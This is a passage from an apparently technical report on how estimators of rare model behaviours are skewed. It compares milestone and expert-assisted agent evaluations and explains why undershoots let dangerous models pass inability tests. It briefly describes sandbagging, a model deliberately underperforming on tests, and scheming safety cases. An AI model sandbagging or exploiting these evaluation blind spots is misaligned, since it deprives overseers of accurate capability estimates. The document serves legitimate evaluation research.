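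They also tested the effect of changing the event's definition after sampling. For the opening in the first table, they lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the probability from 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.34 × 10⁻⁴, and then estimated the new probability from the old samples. A weighted ensemble gave 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues gave 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times too low. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2024) that learns which partial answers are promising, gave 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, about six times too low. Both methods had concentrated their samples on the narrower event, so their proposals produced the newly included answers either very rarely, which causes skew, or never, which causes a true bias.

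### Harmful answers from larger models

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, give harmful answers to six categories of request, which makes 12 settings. These events are not very rare, because their rates were between 0.17% and 3.8% in a direct sample of 10,000 answers. Each method was allowed 1,024 answers per run, with five runs per setting. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues used three quarters of those answers for training, which left 256 for the estimate.

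The table compares the mean of the five runs with the direct estimate and averages the size of the error over the 12 settings.

| Method | Settings with a mean too low | Settings with a mean too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 12 | 0 | 80% |
| Angell and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 77% |
| Weighted ensemble, harmfulness score only | 6 | 6 | 48% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations first | 6 | 6 | 18% |

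Some of the mean estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo were too low by 54%, 79% and 100%. In two settings, every run returned zero. In a third, the direct estimate was 1.7 × 10⁻³, but the method's mean was 3 × 10⁻²⁹. The method produced some harmful answers in that setting, but their weights were tiny because the original model would almost never give those answers. An estimate can therefore be far too low even when the method finds examples of the event.

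The method of Angell and colleagues overshot the true rate in two settings, both times by 129%. The true rates were 0.25% and 0.43%. In both settings, only 0.39% of the answers used for the estimate were harmful, or one in 256, so each run's estimate was based on about one harmful answer. With so few harmful answers, a sample that contains even one can easily give an estimate that is too high.

Percentages make the overshoots look worse than the undershoots. An estimate 129% too high is 2.3 times the true value, whereas one 79% too low is off by a factor of almost five. No undershoot can exceed 100%, so an estimate of zero and one that is 26 orders of magnitude too small are both about 100% too low.

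Direct sampling would have done well here. The mean of five runs, each with 1,024 ordinary answers, would typically have differed from the reference by about 16%, including the error in the reference itself. Only the best version of the weighted ensemble came close to that accuracy. The experiment shows that estimates from small samples can be badly wrong even for fairly common events, but it does not test the methods on events too rare for direct sampling. Five runs are also too few to show the upper tail of a skewed estimator, so the weighted ensemble's even split between high and low errors is weak evidence against skew.

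### More than 300 events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events and had more precise reference values. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 of them, a chosen token had to appear somewhere in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the rarest of these had probabilities near 10⁻⁹. In ten others, three chosen tokens had to appear. In the remaining 63, a classifier's profanity score had to exceed a threshold.

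The researchers use an altered copy of the model as their proposal. They can train it without any examples of the event, but they need a related quantity that training can raise step by step, such as the probability of the target token at each position. They then draw fresh answers from the copy and weight them exactly, which keeps the estimator unbiased.

They measured accuracy by the quantile log error, the 95th percentile of

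|log₁₀(estimate/p)|

over many repetitions. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates lie within a factor of ten of the true probability. Besides avoiding the problem with the average squared error described earlier, this measure penalizes false reassurance. Estimates of 0.1p and 1.9p are equally far from p in absolute terms, but their log errors are 1 and 0.28.

Estimates from 128 samples each had an average quantile log error of 1.17 on the 60 single-token events for GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For a typical event, this means 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Direct sampling with 128 samples would almost certainly have given zero for all 60 events. However, training each proposal took another 38,400 samples.

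The quantile log error measures the size of the errors but not their direction. If the estimates for an event were unbiased and log-normal, a value of 1.17 would correspond to an s of about 1.2. The median estimate would then be about half the true probability, and 72% of estimates would be too low. Of the estimates that were wrong by more than a factor of 15, about 96% would be too low.

The measure also leaves out the worst 5% of errors, which may include the overshoots that make the average correct. In the earlier network example, 99% of the estimates miss the main route and are about 11 times too low, but the quantile log error is only about 1.3. A value near 1 therefore means that most estimates are roughly right, but nearly all of them may still have missed the main route.

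Yang and colleagues also calculated how many samples each method needs to reach a quantile log error of 1. Direct sampling needs about 3/p, because with that many samples the chance of zero successes is 5% and a tenfold overshoot is extremely unlikely. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, that is 77 to 92 million answers on average, depending on the length of the text. Their method needed about 250 to 1,100. Even with training included, it took about 950 to 1,750 times less compute than direct sampling.

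The method needed about 1,450 samples for ten-token answers on Gemma-2, compared with about 350 on GPT-2 Small. It also needed more samples for events that can happen in more ways. It needed 1,152 samples when "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear in that order, which had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and 4,096 when they could appear in any order, even though that event was three times as likely. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the proposal having to cover all six possible orders.

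### Why the other methods failed

Several methods that Yang and colleagues used for comparison produced few or no examples of the event. The classical cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the sampled answers that score best, weighting them by their probability under the original model. For three target tokens, 64,000 fresh samples from the resulting proposals contained the target 64, 1 and 1 times, compared with about 39, 0.7 and 0.1 expected from direct sampling. Versions that directly altered the activations or output scores never produced a token with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ in up to 98,304 training samples.

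Without the weights, the cross-entropy method failed in a different way. When the researchers used it to retrain the model, the proposal concentrated on answers already sampled, and the estimates were severely too low. The importance weights were still exact, so the formula was unbiased, and the low estimates came from skew caused by undersampling the other answers.

Yang and colleagues' adaptation of twisted sequential Monte Carlo was on average slightly less efficient than direct sampling on ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. Its repeated copying left samples with only a few distinct beginnings, much as the splitting runs in the two-channel experiment descended from a few ancestors.

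The step-by-step method of Dorman and colleagues found no examples of the three rare events described earlier, but it did better on two tokens that were more common, with estimates of 0.97 and 0.65 times the true probability. On the same five tokens, Yang and colleagues' own method gave estimates from 0.65 to 1.36 times the true probability, and three of the five were too low. Five estimates are too few to measure the skew, but they show how well Yang and colleagues' method can work when its training target matches the event.

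Yang and colleagues mainly had to control how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few easily found answers and neglects the rest of the event, so most estimates are far too low. If it is too strong, the event remains rare under the proposal, and many batches contain no example of it and give an estimate of zero. They adjust the penalty during training based on the effective sample size, but that measure does not reveal neglected answers.

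## Do milestone and expert-assisted estimates of AI agents err in the same direction?

The estimators in the last section were tested on short texts. Evaluators have used simpler procedures for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Two of the best known come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). The milestone method multiplies the agent's success rates on ordered parts of the task. In expert best-of-N, a human expert helps the agent choose its actions, and a correction then lowers the estimate to account for the help.

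In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the milestone and expert-assisted methods with direct sampling on ten tasks. Both methods gave estimates that were too low on all ten. Most of the error was true bias, which more runs do not remove. Under other conditions, either method can overestimate.

### The milestone method

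The evaluator divides the task into k milestones that the agent is supposed to complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones, runs it several times, and records how often it succeeds. The estimate is the product of these rates, which approximates

p = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁).

Suppose an agent has to rent a server, install a program on it, and earn enough money to pay the next bill. In ten attempts at each part, it succeeds 5, 2 and 4 times. Multiplying these success rates gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%, for the whole task. If that is the true rate, there is a 66% chance that ten attempts at the whole task would all fail. As in multilevel splitting, the product also varies less than a direct estimate.

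The choice of starting states determines what the product estimates. Phuong and colleagues used states prepared from a human-written solution. Højmark and colleagues continued from randomly chosen runs in which the agent itself had passed the previous milestone. Their method is therefore a form of multilevel splitting with the milestones as levels, so the plain product is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the agent passes every milestone in order. With human-written starting states, the product is not guaranteed to be unbiased, because the agent might never reach those states by itself.

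### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues used an expert's help when the agent could not get past a milestone. At each step, the model proposes N possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gives them. The expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Choosing the action at position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). If the expert picks positions 1, 3 and 1 in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48, or 2.1%.

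This factor comes from information theory. The values 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over positions. Under that distribution, telling the agent to take proposal i conveys log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, and the estimate is 2^(−B), where B is the total number of bits. The method therefore measures how much help the expert gave. Højmark and colleagues point out that it is also a kind of importance sampling, with the expert's choices as the proposal distribution. The correct factor would then be the importance weight, which depends on how likely the agent was to make progress unaided, and the position of one choice does not determine that.

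### Ten tasks with measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each part depends on the previous one, which should favour the milestone method. The agents ran code, searched folders and solved logic and arithmetic problems. Four of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 attempted four. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. They ran expert best-of-N three times per task, with 16 proposals at each step.

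They graded the complete runs in two ways. The stricter rule required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order, while the other counted only the final answer. The table shows all results as percentages.

| Task | Milestones | Right final answer | Every milestone in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
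| Debug a program | 2 | 40 | 30 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 25 | 20 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76 | 72 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 48 | 38 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 2 | 95 | 73 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 29 | 27 | 24.8 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |

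When only the final answer counted, the direct success rate was above the milestone method's 97.5% limit in seven of the ten tasks. Two of these misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, are weak evidence. Their limits were 23.2% and 75.3%, less than two percentage points below the direct rates, and a rate measured in 100 runs can easily be off by four points. The misses on the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks are too large to be explained by sampling error.

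The milestone estimate was about 30 times too low for the script task, but within roughly a factor of two for the others. Expert best-of-N estimates were about 4 to more than 400 times too low, and the one for the marathon task rounded to zero. Expert best-of-N also misranked the tasks by difficulty, giving a lower estimate to the freon task, which the agent solved 91% of the time, than to the script task, which it solved 3% of the time.

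None of these tasks was a rare event in the sense of the earlier sections. The experiment gives good evidence about what causes the errors, but we can't use it to estimate how large they would be for a task that an agent completes once in a million attempts.

### Routes that the milestones leave out

The two direct rates for each task come from the same 100 runs, so the difference between them gives the number of runs that reached the right final answer without submitting every milestone correctly. There were 33 such runs in the freon task and 33 in the scavenger hunt. The milestone estimates for both tasks were close to the stricter success rate. They were too low because they estimated only the chance of succeeding by one prescribed path.

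An agent can leave that path by reordering the parts, skipping one, or solving the problem in a way the evaluator did not foresee. In one of the arithmetic problems, the evaluators expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to be larger in realistic work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the faults in almost any order.

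More runs do not reduce this error. In the earlier network example, multilevel splitting usually missed the software flaw, but it was right on average because it counted either kind of foothold as progress. If the evaluator makes "guess the password" the first milestone, no run that uses the flaw counts, and the average estimate is 10⁻⁶ instead of the correct 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

### Luck that carries over between parts

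Prepared starting states can make the product too low even if there is only one route. Suppose a task has five parts, and in half of its runs the agent begins with a good plan. It passes each part 90% of the time with a good plan and 10% of the time with a bad one. An evaluator who starts it afresh at each milestone, with a new plan every time, measures a success rate of 50% for each part and multiplies these to get 3.1%. But in a complete run the agent keeps its plan, so the true rate is

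0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%,

about nine times higher. This too is a true bias. Continuing from the agent's own successful runs removes it, because most of those runs contain the good plan.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which an attempt succeeds exactly when a hidden factor is present, which happens with probability r. Two milestones and the whole task each have a success rate of r, but multiplying the two milestone rates gives r².

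### How the bias combines with sampling skew

Suppose a task has four milestones, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent's chance at each does not depend on how it got there. The probability of completing the task through all four is 0.003. The agent also has a 0.006 probability of completing it by a shortcut that skips the second milestone, so the true success rate is 0.009.

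The evaluator runs ten attempts at each milestone, as Phuong and colleagues did. The agent has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts at the last milestone, which makes the estimate zero because the milestone success rates are multiplied together. Across all four milestones, the chance of a zero estimate is 44%. The median estimate is 0.0012, and only about 9% of evaluations give an estimate above the true value of 0.009.

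The median estimate is therefore 7.5 times too low. Ignoring the shortcut lowers the average estimate from 0.009 to 0.003, and sampling skew puts the median lower still, at 0.0012. With 1,000 attempts per milestone, the skew almost disappears and most estimates lie between 0.0026 and 0.0034, which is precise but still about three times too low.

Real evaluations produce such zeros. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at all four milestones of "Implement paper", one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks. The plain product is then zero, whether the agent's true chance at each milestone is 5% or 0%.

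Instead of using the plain product, Phuong and colleagues assumed beforehand that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible for each milestone, then updated this assumption with the results. With s successes in n attempts, the average success rate becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), so ten failures in ten attempts give 1/12 instead of zero. In the four-milestone example, this raises the average estimate from 0.003 to 0.0069. That is closer to the true rate of 0.009, but only because two errors partly cancel.

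The rule can also produce a large overestimate. If the agent's true chance at a milestone is one in a million, ten failures still count as 1/12, which is about 83,000 times too high. The error goes the other way for easy milestones, since ten successes out of ten count as 11/12. Twenty milestones that the agent never fails would give an estimate of 18%. Both errors are true biases at a given number of attempts, but they shrink as the evaluator makes more attempts, unlike the bias from ignored routes.

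### Why the expert correction is usually worse

In expert best-of-N, the factor for a step is never above 1/2, even if every proposal would have worked. If an agent makes progress 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, its true success rate is 36%, but the estimate can't exceed 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. On the repeated doubling task, the agent almost never failed, but its estimate was 0.4%, which is the result when the expert accepts the first proposal at each of eight steps (2⁻⁸ = 0.39%).

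Højmark and colleagues argue that no other formula for converting bits into probabilities would solve the problem. A trivial step at the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so a formula that uses only the bits must give both tasks the same probability.

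They also tried replacing the factor with the fraction of ten proposals that the expert judged would make progress, instead of using the position of the first useful proposal. On the same ten tasks, the estimates ranged from 0.26 to 1.26 times the direct success rate. This was a large improvement, but eight of the ten were still too low. Using this fraction assumes that the remaining proposals are dead ends, although an agent can sometimes recover from a poor step.

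Expert best-of-N can give estimates that are too high when useful proposals are rare. Suppose only one proposal in 100 makes progress at a certain step. The chance that at least one of 16 proposals does so is 15%. If a useful proposal is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, the factor for that step averages about 0.06 in the runs where the expert finds one, which is six times too high. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages because a probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. With that rule, the average estimate for a task with three such steps would be more than 200 times too high.

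Counting failed runs as zero would leave only a small bias, with estimates averaging 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶. But the estimates would be severely skewed, because only one run in 300 would get through all three steps, and an evaluation with three runs would return zero 99% of the time. All ten tasks in the experiment were much easier than this, which is a reason not to assume that expert best-of-N always underestimates.

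### When prepared starting states are too good

A human-written solution may leave the agent in a better position than its own work would. In the script task, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 attempts, and those seven solutions were poor. Continuing from them gave an estimate of 0.1%. Starting the second part from a human-written solution instead gave 4.3%, which is above both direct rates in the table. Those direct rates rest on only one and three successes, so 4.3% may not be far wrong, but the starting state alone changed the estimate about fortyfold. In other early trials, though, human-written solutions lowered the agent's performance.

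A robot experiment allows a cleaner comparison. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that has to walk through a door and then go to an object. Multiplying the success rates of the two skills, each tested separately, predicts 89%, but the robot completed the sequence only 71% of the time. It often came through the door facing the wrong way, with the object out of view. In the full sequence, it got through the door 85% of the time and then reached the object in 83% of those cases, and multiplying these two rates gives the observed 71%. The 89% prediction was too high because the separate tests had used better starting positions. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for robots that handle objects. Their skills worked from saved starting positions but became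 unreliable after earlier skills had shifted the gripper or displaced an object.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.6 could do the statistical comparison when they received it as a separate task. None passed this stage in the full pipeline, where it depends on the results of all the earlier stages.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated one possible cause. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. At the hundredth turn, models that answered without reasoning first were more accurate after an error-free history than after one with mistakes, and this was also true of larger models.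 A milestone test that starts from an error-free history would therefore overestimate how well such a model continues its own work. The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, so it may matter less for current agents, most of which also reason first.

Prepared states do little harm to an estimate when the task allows only one correct state at each step, but few dangerous tasks have this structure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses one task that does, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with the strategy written into the prompt. The paper estimates the error rate from a random sample of steps, assuming that all earlier steps were correct. Any run that is still free of errors when it reaches a sampled step must be in exactly the assumed state.

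Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the general condition the transport assumption. It requires that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone be no higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. They note that the milestone test does not check this. If the prepared states are better than those the agent reaches on its own, the assumption may hold by a wide margin, and the product of the milestone pass rates may be too high. The assumption fails when the agent does better in deployment, for instance because it learns from earlier attempts.

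### Products and assistance scores since 2024

By 2026, researchers were using the product of the success rates mainly as a prediction to compare with complete runs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends calculating it before running the full task, so that any difference between the prediction and the result shows what the task's length adds. It also distinguishes success rates measured along one compatible path from those measured at independently chosen, clean starting states, which might never occur together in a real run.

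*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compared predicted and observed success rates on chains of up to 20 dependent requests to online services. GPT-5.5 passed individual steps 94.9% of the time on average, which implies a success rate of 0.949²⁰, or 35%, for a full chain, but it completed 72.7%. Over a larger set of results, the predicted and observed rates were nearly equal for two steps (84.3% and 84.4%) but not for 20 (41.4% and 74.4%). Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a full chain has to pass only the final check and the earlier checks on which later steps depend. As with the freon task, counting only what matters for the outcome raises the success rate above the product of the step rates. The humanoid robot's success rate was below that product, so the direction of the error can't be assumed without complete runs of the task in question.

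Milestones are also still used to measure progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends them because they show gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail result would hide. They can also show where an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tests whether security agents reuse what they obtained earlier, and reports that most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were runs that never reached the point where reuse was possible.

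The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts completed steps without converting them into a probability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the average on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, with the same computing budget per run. The best run reached step 22. An average of 9.8 steps does not determine the chance of completing all 32, because the remaining steps may be easy or nearly impossible. Later in 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, often enough for an evaluator to estimate the probability by counting successes.

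Newer measures of assistance avoid the faulty correction because they don't estimate a probability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent more and more help until it succeeds, then reporting how much it needed. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) plots the success rate against the number of intermediate goals that a helper program supplies, and uses the area under the curve as a score. Neither result measures how often the agent would succeed alone, so neither can directly support a claim that its chance of doing so is below a stated limit.

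Højmark and colleagues recommended a different replacement, rare-event simulation, and named weighted ensemble as a candidate method. Liu and colleagues have since applied weighted ensemble to short texts. The method requires no fixed order of milestones and counts every route to the final outcome, so it removes the bias that caused most of the milestone method's error. An evaluator using it on an agent would have to save and copy the state of every machine the agent has changed. The estimates would also still be subject to sampling skew.

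## Why is an undershoot especially dangerous for a claim of inability?

To support a claim of inability, a developer can set a limit L on the model's chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt. The model passes if its estimated chance is below L. An estimate that is too low can let a dangerous model pass, and one that is too high can make a safe model fail. With a right-skewed estimator, wrong passes can be much more common than wrong failures.

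### The chance of a wrong pass

Suppose the estimates are log-normal with s = 2, so that ln(estimate/p) has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. A model whose true rate is 5L passes if its estimate is less than a fifth of that rate. Since ln(1/5) = −1.61, the chance of this is

Φ((−1.61 + 2)/2) = Φ(0.195) = 58%.

A model whose true rate is L/5 fails only if its estimate is more than five times that rate, which has a probability of

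1 − Φ((1.61 + 2)/2) = 1 − Φ(1.80) = 3.6%.

Both models are a factor of five from the limit. If the estimates had the same scatter on a logarithmic scale but a median equal to p, each model would get the wrong result 21% of the time.

The table shows the chance of passing for other true rates and other amounts of scatter.

| True rate | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/5 | 98% | 96% | 98% |
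| L | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| 5L | 13% | 58% | 83% |
| 10L | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| 100L | 0.002% | 10% | 49% |

At s = 2, a model is more likely to fail than to pass only if its true rate is above 7.4L. At s = 3, even a model whose true rate is 100 times the limit passes about half the time.

A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a fail. Suppose half of the tested models have a true rate of 5L and half have L/5. At s = 2, 92% of the models that fail have a true rate above the limit, but so do 37% of the models that pass. The passing models have an average true rate of twice the limit.

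### What a tenfold error means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Over 100,000 attempts, this is 9.5% for p = 10⁻⁶ and 63% for p = 10⁻⁵. A developer whose estimate is ten times too low may therefore conclude that the model will probably fail every time, when it will probably succeed at least once. Over 1,000 attempts, these chances are only 0.1% and 1%, so the same error might not change the decision.

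Real attempts use different inputs, and Yang and colleagues point out that the risk in deployment may be an average over many of them, whereas they estimate the probability for one fixed input. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gives the model a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and the others give it none. The average is then 10⁻⁶, and 100,000 randomly chosen prompts have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one success. But an attacker who finds one of the dangerous prompts and tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

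### Why undershoots are harder to notice

When splitting or importance sampling far overestimates a probability, at least one run has usually succeeded. The evaluator can read that run, check that it was graded correctly, and restart it from saved states to see how often each step works. In the earlier network example, a single run that uses the software flaw makes the estimate 91 times too high, but it also shows the evaluator the main route. If no run finds the flaw, the estimate is too low and the evaluator has no sign that the route exists.

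InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel during expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them. These successful runs were important in OpenAI's assessment of the model. A sceptic can check that an exploit works by running it, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a model could never have built one.

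Failed runs can still be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack widely used, well-protected software. The model never produced a complete exploit, but it found credible memory-safety flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program. These near misses show how far the model got on the routes it tried, but they provide little evidence about routes it did not try.

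An estimate can also be too high when no run has succeeded. The rule described in the last section, which turns ten failures into an estimate of 1/12, can give a result thousands of times too high. The evaluator then has no success to examine, but can at least see that the number came from the rule.

### Reruns, outliers and stopping rules

A high estimate may delay a release, so the developer has more reason to look for mistakes and repeat the test than after a low one. If evaluators recheck high estimates more often, the overall procedure can be biased even when the estimator is unbiased.

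At s = 2, a model with a true rate of 5L fails the test 42% of the time. If the developer repeats the test once after a fail and keeps only the new result, the model's chance of passing rises from 58% to 82%, and the average reported estimate falls to 0.46p. Averaging the new result with the old one raises that figure only to 0.73p, because the developer retests only after high results, and retesting tends to lower them.

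Removing outliers has a similar effect. If an evaluator runs 20 repetitions at s = 2 and drops the largest estimate, the expected average of the other 19 is about 0.47p.

Evaluators can also introduce bias by stopping when the results look stable. Suppose an evaluator repeats the network experiment 20 times, stops if no estimate stands out, and otherwise continues to 100 repetitions. The first 20 repetitions have an 82% chance of all missing the software flaw, in which case the evaluator reports about 10⁻⁶. If any of them finds it, the additional repetitions dilute the large estimates. The average report is therefore 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 40% of the true probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, whereas a fixed number of repetitions would give an unbiased estimate.

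Some stopping rules raise the average estimate. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent up to 3,000 times, stops at the first success, and reports 1 divided by the number of attempts, or zero if there is no success. For an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts, the average report is about 8.6 times the true rate. But 99.7% of these evaluations still end without a success, so the evaluator reports zero.

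### When evaluators share a method

Independent evaluators can be a useful check, but less so if they all use the same score function. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of choosing a score function that reveals the main route. If they choose independently, there is a 17% chance that all five miss the route. If they agree on one score function beforehand, that chance rises to 70%, and their five matching estimates may look like strong confirmation.

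Safety arguments can share a weakness in the same way. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They start from a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. The inability claims in that safety case rest on one method of proxy evaluation, so a flaw in the method could undermine all of them.

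Barrett and colleagues argue that companies using AI models would benefit if developers gave them safety cases to build on. Each company would not have to start from scratch, but if the developer's tests missed a route, that route could be missing from every customer's argument too.

### Claims for which a low estimate is cautious

The same skew does little harm when someone wants to show that a capability exists. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate is more than 20 times too high at most 5% of the time. An evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. If the estimate is too low, this conclusion is weaker but still correct.

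High-confidence off-policy evaluation has the same advantage. It uses records of an older decision-making program, or policy, to predict how well a new one would perform. For example, before a company shows customers ads chosen by a new system, it might want to know whether that system would get more clicks. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies importance sampling to the old records to calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward. If the company adopts the policy only when that bound is high enough, an undershoot may make it miss an improvement but is unlikely to make it adopt a bad policy.

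They tested this on 100,000 records from a simplified version of a standard problem in which a car has to climb a hill. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191 and the largest in the data was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. A standard inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million, which is useless because the reward can't be negative.

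Their own method caps the large values. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on the original mean. They choose the cap using a separate twentieth of the data, so that it isn't fitted to the values used for the bound. For the car problem, a cap of about 100 worked best, and the method gave a lower bound of 0.154.

An evaluator claiming that a model is unable to do something needs an upper bound on the probability that it does. Capping the large values would hide the evidence that the model is dangerous. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) warns that the capped lower bound cannot simply be reused as an upper bound.

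Thomas and his co-authors measured the benefit of the skew in a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail and calculated 95% lower bounds on the mean with a t-test. In small samples, these bounds exceeded the true mean less than 5% of the time, so they were safer than intended. The skewness formula given earlier implies that a matching upper bound from 20 values would fall below the true mean about 8% of the time. The paper also notes that the t-test's lower bounds can fail too often for some distributions.

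A missing route is also less harmful here. If the old policy never takes some of the new policy's actions, the estimate is too low on average, so a lower bound remains valid but an upper bound may not.

### Is being right on average enough?

For some decisions, an unbiased estimate is the right one to use, however skewed it is. Suppose an insurer covers many AI models and charges each developer the estimated probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. The premiums then match the losses on average. With 1,000 similar models, the relative error of the total premium is about 0.23 at s = 2 but 2.8 at s = 3, so even an insurer might need a very large number of models before the errors cancel.

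A release decision is not linear in the estimate, because estimates of 2L and 200L both make a model fail. The larger overshoot therefore does not compensate for the dangerous models that passed, even when expected harm is proportional to p. A developer who weighs expected harm against the benefits of release needs the average true rate of models that get a given result. In the example with equal numbers of dangerous and safe models, the models that passed had an average true rate of twice the limit.

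### Can other evidence or a safety margin make up for the skew?

A developer who already has good evidence that a model is safe can accept a weaker test. Suppose earlier evidence shows that only one model in 100 has a true rate of 5L and the others have L/5. A pass at s = 2 then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.6%, so most of the reassurance comes from the earlier evidence.

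Repeated tests help if their errors are independent. A model at 5L passes three independent tests 19% of the time, compared with 58% for one. If all three tests tend to miss the same route, the improvement may be much smaller.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments for inability, based on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, based on evidence that the model lacks a skill the action requires. A model that cannot plan ahead, for example, may be unable to carry out a long campaign of manipulation. An indirect argument can be strong evidence because the evaluator does not have to wait for a rare complete success. But it fails if the model can succeed without the missing skill.

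Both kinds of argument also assume that the model performs as well as it can during testing. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, its results could be lower on every test at once, and more runs would not correct this error.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of problems that can defeat an inability argument about cyberattacks. For example, the designers of an evaluation may have assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability, or similar evaluation methods may have failed before to bring out a model's full ability. The checklist also suggests including at least one threat not discussed in the literature. This could reveal a missed route, but only if someone thinks of the right threat.

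A safety margin requires the estimate to be well below the limit. If a model passes only when its estimate is below L/10, a model at 5L passes 17% of the time instead of 58%. But a model exactly at the limit still passes 44% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes a margin of

exp(s²/2 + 1.645s),

which is about 8.5 for s = 1, 200 for s = 2 and 12,500 for s = 3. The developer therefore has to know how much the estimates vary, which a small set of skewed estimates usually understates.

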